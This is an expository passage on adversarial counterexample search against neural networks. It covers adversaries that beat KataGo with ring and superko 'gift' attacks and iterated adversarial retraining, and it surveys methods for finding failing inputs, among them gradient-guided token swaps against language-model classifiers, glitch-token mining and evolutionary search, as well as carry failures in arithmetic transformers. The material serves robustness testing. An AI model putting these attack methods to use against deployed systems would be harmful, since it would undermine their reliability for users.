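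The activation study can't settle this, even though it found channels that respond to loops. A network that counts liberties twice will produce different activations when a loop closes, even if it doesn't represent that the stones form a loop. Likewise, the faulty adder from the first section behaves differently when a carry crosses a fourth column but has no component that detects long carries.

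A trained network may lack a concept that its design can learn. Firestone describes image classifiers that identified a cat with elephant-textured skin as an elephant. After training on pictures whose texture didn't indicate what they showed, the same kind of network learned to use shape. KataGo is at least partly a similar case, since its judgment of rings improved with suitable examples. In a harder case, nine convolutional networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly better than chance after a million.

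A common reply to all such diagnoses is that people make strange errors too. Buckner (2019) argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often compare machines with an inflated picture of human ability. People see illusions, misread simple sentences and overlook threatened groups in Go. A person can measure two lines, know they are equal, and still see one as longer.

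This is a good objection to the claim that KataGo's mistake proves it thinks in a fundamentally different way from people. It doesn't affect the claim that KataGo misjudges rings, because the rules of Go, not human players, determine which groups survive. Psychologists study human illusions because consistent errors reveal something about how vision works, and consistent errors in a network can be useful for the same reason.

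### Tests for a missing concept

- Vary the surface details. Move the troublesome feature around the board, change its size, swap the colors and replace irrelevant stones. If the failure disappears after most of these changes, the model has probably stumbled on particular details. Give the model extra time or tree search as well, to check that it wasn't merely short of either.
- Build minimal pairs in both directions. Remove the suspected feature from inputs the model gets wrong, and add it to inputs the model gets right. Include control pairs with an equally small but irrelevant change, and use an oracle to check that the correct answer changes only where it should.
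- Predict new results before running the model. Name the inputs that should fail, the direction of the error and whatever should make it larger. Include unusual inputs that should succeed. If two explanations predict the same failures, look for a case where they disagree, such as rings with different numbers of liberties.
- Look for internal evidence. Find the layers where the activations differ between the members of a pair, and use a probe to check whether the correct information is present. Then alter the suspected activations and see whether the answer changes as predicted, since a difference that merely accompanies the error may not be its cause.

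## Retraining on the counterexamples and searching again

Retraining a model on its counterexamples is another way to test whether it lacks a concept. If retraining teaches KataGo how rings work, it should correctly judge even rings of sizes and shapes it has never trained on. If it learns only the examples, a new search should find other rings that it still misjudges. A new counterexample search against a repaired model is called an *adaptive attack*.

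### KataGo's first repair

KataGo's developers used *positional adversarial training*, in which a program starts some of its self-play games from positions it misjudges. From December 2022, about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. Go players then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those too.

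KataGo learned these positions from the end of the game backward. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, Wu wrote that an early retrained network had improved mainly on positions close to the final capture, where tree search can reach the capture and correct the network. Once the network has learned those positions, the search can use the network's better estimates to correct slightly earlier ones, and so on. Wu thought that people could probably still beat this early version by making the loss of the ring inevitable long before the capture.

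Tseng and colleagues report that the repair eventually stopped the original adversary from winning any games. But Wang's team trained that adversary further against the May 2023 KataGo network, and the adversary then won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

### Larger rings and unwanted gifts

Tseng's team attacked two later networks. The table includes the May 2023 result for comparison. "Extra training" excludes any training the adversary received before it faced the repaired KataGo.

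| KataGo network | Adversary | Extra training (GPU-days) | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original ring adversary, trained further | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring adversary with one fixed inner shape | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift adversary | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring adversary | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
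| | | | 65,536 | 56% |

The rising win rates at 4,096 visits don't show that KataGo was getting worse, because a different adversary produced each one.

The first adversary to beat the December 2023 network put nearly the same group of stones inside the ring in every game. The team suspects that KataGo's retraining had blocked many other versions of the attack, leaving the adversary with a narrow one.

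The gift attack depends on the *superko* rule rather than on rings. The rule forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position, since otherwise a game could go on forever. KataGo adds a stone to one of its own where the adversary can capture both. Normally KataGo could capture one stone in return, but that would restore the position before the gift, so the rule forbids it. The adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye for a group that was dead.

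*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. It made its first gift at move 206, offering two stones, which was harmless. At move 344, another gift brought a large dead group back to life. KataGo then lost the game because of a gift on the other side of the board at move 366.

KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. The gift would gain nothing even without the rule. Wu found that changing the superko rule doesn't change the network's predictions in these positions, so the network apparently hasn't learned that the rule matters there. He also found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so the fault seems to be an old one that the search had missed, unlike the standoff problem, which the passing repair had created.

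In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to its training. Against the May 2024 network, the win rate of the ring adversary with the fixed inner shape fell from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits.

Tseng's team then trained the large-ring adversary, which gets KataGo to build a bigger, oblong ring. They stopped training it while it was still improving, because games against a victim using so many visits had come to take a lot of compute. It won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary trained on that network won 27 percent. So KataGo was already vulnerable to large rings before the second repair, and the repair didn't remove that weakness.

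### Nine rounds of attack and defense

*Iterated adversarial training* automates this exchange. Tseng's team started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary, then repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stops rising.
2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary against it.

In the first step, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. In trial runs, a much larger share of games against the adversary weakened KataGo's general play, and a much smaller share slowed the repair.

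Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training on, if it had enough search visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries. Yet it rarely won every game, even though its opponent was a weak player.

The ninth adversary, which no version of KataGo had trained against, won 42 percent of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. Its training, counting all the earlier rounds, took about a quarter as much computing as that version's.

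All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they put different groups inside them. The second used a very large group, the seventh and eighth set up small fights over repeated captures, and the ninth used a diamond of four stones. A human defender could answer all of these the same way, by capturing the inner group before losing the ring.

The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, but the ninth adversary beat all of those versions at 4,096 visits. The earlier three had probably settled on mediocre strategies, and two of them had also trained for a relatively short time. A researcher who stopped before the ninth adversary might have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

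The team also trained two new adversaries against the final version without using any of the intermediate versions. One, the *atari adversary*, started from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits.

This adversary leaves many of its own stones in *atari*, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It also gets KataGo to build its ring with *bamboo joints*, pairs of stones separated by two empty points. These connections are normally secure, but KataGo sometimes failed to complete them in the hand-built position described earlier.

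Completing a connection can itself be a mistake here. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which the adversary spent over 100 moves surrounding the ring and then threatened to split the joints. KataGo protected them at moves 218 and 220, and each move used up some of the ring's liberties. At move 222 KataGo could have captured one of the many stones in atari, but it made another bad move, and the adversary captured the whole ring.

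The second new adversary began from the fully trained original and won 91 percent of games at 512 visits. It passes on its first few moves. When KataGo is White, it could pass in reply and win immediately on the points White gets for moving second, but one of its default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats this adversary when it plays Black. Tseng's team think they would have found a different ring attack if they had trained with the other setting.

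### How narrow was the learning?

These results suggest that KataGo learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covers them all. The final version from the nine rounds had beaten rings with large and small inner groups, but then lost to one whose inner group was a diamond, which a person who understands rings would treat like any other inner group.

Tseng and colleagues propose a more exact version of this comparison with people. A program is not *human-robust* if an all-knowing observer could pick moments for a person of ordinary skill to take over, and that person would consistently and intentionally do much better without the benefit of hindsight. All the repaired networks fail this test. An amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the group inside the ring, or decline to give away two stones.

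But the repairs did more than make KataGo memorize a few boards, since they stopped adversaries whose games differ from one another. They also made the attack harder for people. Before the repair, Kellin Pelrine could beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits. Against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, he needed more than 20 attempts to copy the fixed-shape attack, and had to distract KataGo by threatening to capture part of the ring. The large-ring attack was easier, and he won on his third attempt when KataGo used 4,096 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo had a single visit.

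The nine rounds had a mixed effect on how much training a new attack needed. Counting the training it inherited, the atari adversary won more than 60 percent of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, while the original adversary had taken longer to learn to exploit the unrepaired network. At 4,096 visits, however, the atari adversary rarely won even after 1,401 GPU-days, more training than the original had needed to win over 90 percent of its games. So the weakness was still easy to find, but KataGo could now avoid this version of the attack if it searched far enough. The ninth adversary's version still worked, but it took 7,337 GPU-days of training in total.

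The amount of retraining also limits what we can conclude. KataGo's developers initially used counterexamples in less than a tenth of a percent of its training games. The nine-round experiment used a share 225 times as large, so a low share can't be the whole explanation, but those games came from only nine adversaries. Training the defenders took 282 GPU-days, about 1 percent of the compute used to train the original network, while training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days.

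Finding the next attack therefore takes far more resources than stopping a known one. Tseng's team suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks, which would require a faster way to find them. Nine rounds are too few to rule out full robustness by this route.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, Wu gives a reason to doubt that there is one simple concept to learn. A race between two groups depends on many things, including which liberties they share, the size of their eyes and whether other groups are involved, and each of these can combine with a ring in different ways. He says people often grasp the key idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of many of the combinations.

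Some of KataGo's remaining errors might therefore come from the difficulty of the race and not from the ring. Minimal pairs, in which moving one stone opens the ring, could help separate the two causes. If KataGo evaluates the race correctly only when the ring is open, the ring is still causing errors. If it gets both versions wrong, the position may just be hard.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because KataGo misjudges rare configurations of large rings. Nate Morse told Lantz in August 2026 that the most obvious attacks no longer work, though Morse didn't report a test.

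No one seems to have published an adaptive attack on any KataGo network released since May 2024. Tseng's team didn't test the strongest network available at that time, because KataGo had just introduced a larger type and adapting their software to it would have taken too much work.

KataGo has changed a great deal since. Its developers announced a very strong large network on the training site in April 2026, and the first official release to support transformers in July. They began switching self-play to transformers in late August, and the highest-rated network is now a transformer. In September they reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back and that they were experimenting with fixes.

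The new design may well change how often KataGo misjudges rings, but earlier experiments give little reason to expect it to eliminate the errors. The transformer that Tseng's team trained rarely lost to the original adversary, but it lost most of its games to one trained against it. That transformer's results may not apply to KataGo's current networks because, unlike them, it was weaker than the best convolutional networks and had a much shorter training run.

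KataGo's ratings can't settle the question either. They come from more than two million games between KataGo networks. The developers include a variety of networks so that cycles of wins don't distort the ratings, but none of those networks was trained specifically to attack rings.

### A procedure for retesting a repaired model

1. **Set aside whole kinds of counterexample before retraining.** For rings, a tester could train on small inner groups and keep the large ones for the retest. Randomly dividing a collection of positions would put near copies of the training examples into the test, and the model could pass by remembering them.

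2. **Test fixed positions as well as full games.** A repaired Go program may win by avoiding rings while still misjudging them. Starting from a finished ring removes that option. The test should include rings that really are safe, because a model that has learned to call every ring doomed would get all the dangerous ones right.

3. **Train fresh adversaries from several starting points.** An adversary that already attacks rings is a good way to find leftover variants. One from before that discovery has more freedom to find something else. Tseng's team started both the gift adversary and the atari adversary from the same early checkpoint. The first found a new kind of weakness and the second found rings again. At least one adversary should stay out of all later retraining, so that it remains a fair test.

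4. **Give each search the same computing budget.** Run the same search against the original model and the repaired one, and count any training that an adversary inherited. Otherwise a failed attack may just mean that the testers stopped sooner. Report results at several levels of tree search, since an attack that wins easily at 512 visits may almost disappear at 4,096.

5. **Check ordinary strength.** The original KataGo won 66 percent of its games against the version from the nine rounds, with 4,096 visits each. That version had therefore lost some general skill in exchange for partial protection. A retest should also look for new faults that the repair caused.

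## Searching for single inputs when gradients do not help

A Go adversary can use many moves to set up a mistake by KataGo. Many other models take one input, such as an equation, and return one answer, so the adversary must find a single input that produces a wrong answer.

Finding an input that fools an image classifier is usually easy for anyone who has the model's weights. The *gradient* gives, for each pixel, how much the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker can use it to change every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the small increases in loss add up to a wrong label. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after these changes, so the right answer hasn't changed.

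Symbols can't be changed in such small steps. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. An attacker could shift an embedding slightly, but nobody could type in an embedding that doesn't match a real token. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) points out that such embeddings also have little meaning to the model.

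Swapping a whole token often makes the input invalid or changes the right answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Changing "good" to "bad" should change the label, so the attack allowed only swaps between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. Under these and a few other restrictions, one or two swaps caused errors on only 41 reviews, 2 percent of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

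Models that write out their reasoning or use tools also lack a usable gradient. They choose one token at a time, and a tiny change to the input either leaves that token the same or replaces it entirely. Researchers can replace this choice with a smooth approximation, but when *Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) tried this to train a model that writes prompts, the results were generally worse.

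### Estimating the effect of a swap

Gradients can still suggest which swaps to try. If token a has embedding e(a) and token b has embedding e(b), then replacing a with b changes the loss by roughly

(e(b) − e(a)) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. A 20-token input and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about a million single swaps. Testing them directly would take a million runs of the model, while this formula ranks them all after one run forward and one backward. Ebrahimi's team used the same idea on single characters in news articles, where a typo rarely changes the meaning. They got the classifier to choose a wrong topic with at least 90 percent confidence for more than 90 percent of the articles they tried.

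The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the two tokens. Suppose the loss follows the curve sin(x) and the current token is at 0, where the slope is 1. For a token at 0.1, the estimated increase of 0.1 is almost right. For a token at 3, the estimated increase is 3, but the true increase is 0.14.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how much this matters in *ADAPT*, where they searched for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of a small language model. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks they sampled, whereas an accurate estimate would have put nearly all of them near the top. The top ranks did contain a disproportionate share of the largest improvements.

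The formula also scores each swap separately, so it misses combinations. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that produces a certain output only when the last two tokens are the same. No token makes that output more likely by itself, so averaging each token's effect over many inputs does not reveal the pattern.

A swap can also change the right answer. Suppose a model correctly answers 42 for 12 + 30, and an attacker looks for swaps that raise the loss on "42". Changing 12 to 13 raises it a lot, but only because the model can add. The attacker has to work out the new right answer after every swap, and the gradient doesn't account for this change in the answer.

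### Checking every input

If there are few enough inputs, a tester can run the model on all of them. *Glitch tokens* are good candidates for this. A language model handles these tokens so badly that it can't even repeat them when asked. A vocabulary has at most a few hundred thousand tokens, and each check takes one short query, so checking them all is practical and gives a complete list. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead used gradients to pick out 2,000 suspicious tokens in each of ten models. An average of 980 per model turned out to be glitches, but a ranked search like this leaves an unknown number unfound.

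The compute needed grows quickly with input length. The models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives 2.3 billion possible pairs. They ran 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each type of text they tested, but those models had at most four layers.

### Sampling by a property that might be hard

When there are too many inputs to check, a tester can divide them into groups by some property and sample each group equally. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. Each number could be up to a million. Of the trillion possible pairs, about 61 percent have a GCD of 1, and only about 6 in 100,000 have a GCD of 100.

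Charton therefore built a second test set. He picked a target k between 1 and 100, drew two numbers with no common factor, and multiplied both by k. This gave him about 1,000 pairs for each GCD. One model scored 96.8 percent on random pairs but got only 38 of the 100 GCDs right. Another scored 99.1 percent and got 73 right.

Sorting the errors by GCD also exposed the heuristic. A model given numbers in decimal notation answered 5 when the GCD was 15, and 1 when it was 7. It had learned to recognize divisors that can be identified from a number's last digits, such as 2, 5 and 10, but not 3 or 7.

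This method takes little more work to run than an ordinary test, but someone has to think of the right property. For example, Go testers could have sampled equally from openings, middlegames and endgames and still have seen almost no rings of stones.

### Random inputs and automatic shrinking

Software testers often have no particular property in mind. Tools such as QuickCheck generate random inputs until one fails, then simplify it:

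1. Write a rule that every correct answer must satisfy, and a generator of random inputs.
2. Run random inputs until one breaks the rule.
3. List slightly smaller versions of that input, and move to the first that still fails.
4. Repeat the third step until no smaller version fails.

The last two steps are called *shrinking*. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) gives an example in which a randomly generated failing input is a tree of 31 nodes, only one of which matters. In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), programs of 20 to 40 instructions that triggered one bug shrank to four instructions.

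The result may not be the simplest failure, because shrinking never backtracks. For example, the adding machine from the first section drops long carries. Lowering one digit at a time could shrink 45,278 + 14,725 to 5,275 + 4,725. Lowering any digit further would break the chain of carries, so shrinking stops there and never reaches the more revealing 9,999 + 1. The stopping point is still useful, because every smaller neighbor that passes forms a near-minimal pair with it.

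Generators matter at least as much as shrinking. Keles and colleagues tested three tools on 58 tasks involving faulty code for a type of sorted tree. Each tool failed on half of the tasks when it built random trees and discarded the invalid ones. QuickCheck succeeded on every task within a second when it instead built trees by inserting random entries, which always gives a valid tree. Shrinking can still make a valid input invalid, and *AutoDiDact* (2026) warns that a check that tests only for failure may accept the result.

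*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies a related method to language models by removing worked examples from a prompt. Ordinary shrinking assumes that an input either always fails or never does, as *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out, but a model that samples its answers may fail on the same input only some of the time. If a model gets a question wrong 30 percent of the time, a single run misses the failure 70 percent of the time. Ten independent runs miss it only about 3 percent of the time, but they take ten times as much compute.

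### Evolving failures of a symbolic integrator

Evolutionary search also starts with random changes, but it uses the failures it has found to produce more. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) used it on a transformer that other researchers had trained to integrate mathematical functions. The transformer proposes several answers and ranks them by probability. On three test sets, at least one of its top ten answers was correct for 95.6, 99.5 and 99.6 percent of problems.

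Answers to integration problems are easy to check because differentiating a correct integral gives back the original function. Ordinary algebra software can do this check without solving the problem. If the software ran out of time, the team counted the answer as correct.

Their program, SAGGA, treats each problem as a tree, with operations at the branches and numbers or x at the ends. By default it works as follows:

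1. Start with a few simple problems: 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1.
2. Make about 1,000 mutated problems by replacing a number, changing an operation or adding a term. Because these edits apply to the tree, every result is a valid expression.
3. Run the network on each problem and check its first answer.
4. Give each problem a *fitness* of 1 divided by its length if the answer is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Short failures therefore score highest.
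5. Save the fittest problems in an archive.
6. Sort the candidates into ten clusters of similar problems, and take the fittest from each as the starting points for the next round.
7. Stop when the archive holds 1,000 failures.

Each round took about four minutes on one graphics processor, and the default search needed three rounds. The clustering keeps the search from filling the archive with variants of a single failure.

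In one run, SAGGA could change only the numbers. The network correctly integrated the constant −103 as −103x, but for −104 it returned x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625. A network that used the rule for constants, which turns k into kx, would integrate both correctly. The network could also integrate 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22, and 13 cos(82x) − 59 but not 13 cos(83x) − 59.

The team also wrote families of problems by hand, with random coefficients from 1 to 100. The last row of the table uses powers and roots of x that the network could integrate separately.

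| Problem | First answer wrong | None of 10 answers right | None of 50 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁x | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| Sum of two powers or roots | 84.9% | 72.4% | 70.8% |

The first two rows require only dividing by 2 or copying the coefficients into a template. The next two require dividing by other numbers, which the network does unreliably. The failure in the last row is the most striking, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and the network correctly integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately. For x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴, it answered x²⁰⁵/205.

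For k₁x⁴², the network's 50 candidates always included a right answer, but the network often ranked it too low. Generating more candidates doesn't solve the underlying problem. On the simple hand-written families, the network gave its first answer an average probability of 94 percent even when none of its 500 candidates was right.

Some of the failures SAGGA finds are poor counterexamples, because the oracle can reject a wrong answer but doesn't check whether the network could have given a right one. They include functions such as xˣ, whose integral has no known formula, and others whose integrals need special functions that were missing from the training data. Welleck and colleagues label these "exploits" and list them separately, but their examples of failures close to solved problems include one containing tan(2x²), whose integral has no elementary formula either.

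Failures were also easy to find, since finding 1,000 in three rounds means that at least a third of the mutated problems failed. Every correct answer has a fitness of zero, so the search has no guidance until it finds its first failure. If only one problem in a million failed, it would be searching at random. A graded fitness, such as the probability the network gives to a correct answer, could help find rare failures.

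### Discrete search in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often combine older ones. ADAPT builds its first inputs by adding likely tokens and keeping the best candidates. It then alternates between token swaps chosen using the gradient and swaps chosen for their probability under the language model. It keeps candidates in separate groups so that one early success doesn't displace all the others. ADAPT beat a standard gradient-guided search on 70 percent of 486 internal features. It was designed to activate features, so it is unknown how well it would find inputs that a model answers wrongly.

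Other systems replace random mutations with a language model's suggestions. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes how FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve do this to discover new programs. Attacker models that rewrite text use a similar idea. The paper also cautions that elaborate searches don't always beat simple ones, so it uses random search as a baseline.

Finding more failures doesn't necessarily reveal a new concept. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports a search through natural rewrites of 241 questions that a language model had answered correctly. A score based on the model's internal activations guided the search. The score helped pick out rewrites that made the model fail, but those rewrites didn't form a new family that testers could reuse.

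### Learning from a weaker model's failures

When failures are very rare, earlier versions of the model can guide the search. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested programs that drive a simulated car or keep a simulated human body standing. During training, they recorded each starting situation and whether the program failed. They used these records to train a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates the chance of failure from a starting situation. They then drew a batch of random situations, tested the final program on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the program failed.

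| Median number of trials to find a failure | Random testing | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

For the standing task, random testing would take about 77 hours to find a failure. The predictor took 70 minutes to train and then found one in about 6 minutes. The program had trained for 300,000 trials, and even that many random tests would have had less than a 95 percent chance of exposing a failure.

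A simpler alternative is to retest the situations that caused failures during training. This found no failures in one of the five standing programs, because the program had learned to handle those situations while still failing on others.

The predictor can also help estimate a failure rate. If a tester tries some kind of situation ten times as often as it naturally occurs, each failure there should count only a tenth as much. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 trials, compared with 510,000 for random testing, to estimate the standing program's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent reliability. But if the predictor wrongly rates some failures as very unlikely, the estimate will often be too low.

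The method assumes that the final model fails in similar ways to its predecessors. This assumption can fail, as when one early KataGo checkpoint resisted a strategy that beat much stronger networks. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor when estimating risk, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Constraint solvers

A *constraint solver* takes a list of conditions and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Software testers use solvers to find inputs that send a program down different paths. *SEDCoT* (2026) uses this technique when translating old code. Suppose a program crashes only if x × y = 391 and both numbers are greater than 1. Random testing will rarely hit this case, but a solver can find 17 and 23.

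For a very small neural network, a tester can write the network's calculations as conditions, add the condition that the answer is wrong, and give them all to a solver. The solver then finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. No other method described here can prove that there are no counterexamples without checking every input.

Solvers usually run out of time on larger networks. Many networks use units that are either on or off for a given input, and 300 such units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but not nearly enough for a modern language model. The tester also needs a precise definition of a wrong answer, which exists for addition but not for most questions in ordinary language. With large models, solvers are more useful for creating test questions, such as logic puzzles with exactly one solution, and for checking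 the answers.

### Choosing a method

The first step usually depends on the number of possible inputs. If the model can run on all of them, testing every input is the best method. Otherwise, a random sample with the same budget as the search should come first, both to show whether failures are common and to serve as a baseline. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), for example, found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random questioning when testing assistants that answer questions about meetings.

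Methods that choose each input carefully are more useful when the oracle takes a lot of time or labor. Even algebra software can be slow. Welleck's team needed about five minutes to check one answer to each of 3,000 problems, and more than two hours to check up to 50 answers to each. If people have to judge the answers, an evolutionary search that produces 1,000 candidates per round is impractical, but a failure predictor may still be practical.

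| Method | Best suited to | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enumeration | Small sets of inputs | Gray-box | Too slow for longer inputs |
| Stratified sampling | Large sets with a suspected hard property | Gray-box | Misses properties nobody suspected |
| Random generation and shrinking | Fairly common failures and a cheap oracle | Gray-box | Misses rare failures; may stop at a confusing example |
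| Evolutionary search | Failures that resemble one another, with a cheap oracle | Gray-box | No guidance before the first failure; drifts to unfair inputs |
| Failure predictor | Rare failures and expensive tests | Earlier versions or their training records | Misses failures that are new to the final model |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps that keep the right answer the same | Weights | Misjudges distant tokens and combinations |
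| Constraint solver | Very small networks with exact rules | Weights | Runs out of time |

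## Edge cases that break transformers trained on arithmetic and algorithms

Small transformers trained on arithmetic are good subjects for counterexample search. A calculator can supply the correct answers, researchers already know a general algorithm for the task, and the networks are small enough that a wrong answer can be traced to its cause. The networks described here fail on inputs of the same lengths they trained on, so unfamiliar length doesn't explain their errors.

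### How rare long carries are

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so a column in a random sum creates a carry with probability 0.45. Ten pairs add up to exactly 9. A column like this creates no carry of its own but passes on any carry it receives. The probability that a given column creates a carry and the next k columns all pass it on is therefore

0.45 × 0.1ᵏ

| Columns that pass the carry on (k) | Probability | Random sums needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
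|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 66 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 670 |
| 3 | 0.045% | 6,700 |
| 4 | 0.0045% | 67,000 |
| 5 | 0.00045% | 666,000 |

In 314,159 + 685,844 = 1,000,003, the units add to 13 and every other column adds to 9, so the carry passes through five columns. Anyone who understands carrying can write down such a sum in a minute, but a tester using random six-digit numbers needs about 666,000 sums to find one. Longer numbers give the carry chain more places to start, but with ten digits there are only five, so the tester still needs about 133,000 sums.

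The formula also explains why the imaginary adding machine from the first section scores so high even though it drops a carry after three columns. In a five-digit sum, a carry chain long enough to cause this error can start only in the units or tens column, so the machine fails on 2 × 0.045 = 0.09 percent of random sums.

### A network that looks two columns to the right

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. It had three *attention heads*, which move information between positions. Like a language model, it wrote its answer from left to right, so it had to compute whether a carry would reach the highest digit before it had written any of the lower ones.

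The network could add 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but was unreliable on sums like 445 + 555, where it passes through two. By disabling parts of the network, Quirke and Barez worked out how it computes a typical digit of the answer:

- One head adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries.
- Another checks whether the next column to the right adds to ten or more, or to exactly 9.
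- The last head checks whether the column after that adds to ten or more.

The rest of the layer combines the three results, though the researchers inferred this step and didn't test it directly.

The network gets the thousands digit of 445 + 555 wrong, writing 0 instead of 1. The hundreds digits sum to 9, so the thousands digit depends on whether the tens produce a carry. The tens digits also sum to 9, and the network treats this as no carry because 9 is less than ten. But the units do produce a carry, which raises the tens to ten, and the network doesn't use the units when computing the thousands digit. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it. A second network, with a different random start and training method, had the same weakness.

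In a five-digit sum, a carry that passes through at least two columns can start in three places, so this procedure should fail on 3 × 0.45 percent = 1.35 percent of random sums. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), reports 12,621 errors in a million sums, or 1.26 percent, for a one-layer network of this kind. If the test sums were uniformly random, the two-column limit could account for nearly all the errors.

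The two papers differ on the network's output when it fails. For 555 + 446 = 1001, the follow-up gives the network's answer as 0901, while the procedure in the original paper would produce 0001. Both descriptions predict that the network gets this sum wrong, but at least one must be slightly inaccurate about how the network fails.

### Adding rare sums and a second layer

The network failed even though its original training data already included extra long carries. The obvious repair is to add more. In the follow-up, Quirke and colleagues adjusted 60 percent of the training problems to include more known edge cases. For addition, they changed random digits in one of the numbers so that those columns added to 9.

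In the search for a small network that worked, adding more hard sums sped up training but didn't reduce the final error. Giving a single layer four or five heads didn't help either, but using two layers with three heads did.

| Digits per number | Layers | Errors per million sums |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12,621 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 2 | 199 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 |

The deeper networks appear to use a general algorithm. They label each column 1 if its digits add to 10 or more, 0 if they add to 8 or less, and "uncertain" if they add to 9. To find the carry into a column, they take the nearest label to its right that isn't uncertain. For the thousands digit of 445 + 555, the labels to the right are, from left to right, uncertain, uncertain and 1, so the carry is 1. The units column can't receive a carry, so a sum of 9 there is labeled 0, and the procedure always reaches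 an answer.

The team found the components that this algorithm requires in all 27 of their accurate networks that could add. One five-digit network retained 94 percent of its accuracy when they kept only the 48 components they had identified, out of 152, and none when they kept 48 random ones.

This internal evidence matters because random sums rarely test very long carries. Among a million random ten-digit sums, only about 22 contain a carry that passes through five or more columns, and almost certainly none contains a carry from the units column that passes through all nine others.

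The repair therefore required both examples of the missing distinction and a network that could compute it. KataGo seems different, since larger versions also misjudged rings.

How a problem is written can matter as much as the network's size. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that multiplies two four-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. It reached 89 percent accuracy with spaces between the digits and 1 percent without them, apparently because the spaces gave it somewhere to keep track of the carry. The 1 percent figure comes from a single training run.

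Some tests of hard carries are also easier than they look. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers with over 97 percent accuracy on ordinary sums generally stayed accurate when every column produced the largest possible carry, though less so when adding three or four numbers. In 999 + 999, one of its examples, the digits in each column add to 18 and produce a carry regardless of the columns to the right, so the network doesn't have to follow a carry across the number. These networks also wrote the units first, so they didn't need to look ahead for carries.

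### Failures that depend on binary endings

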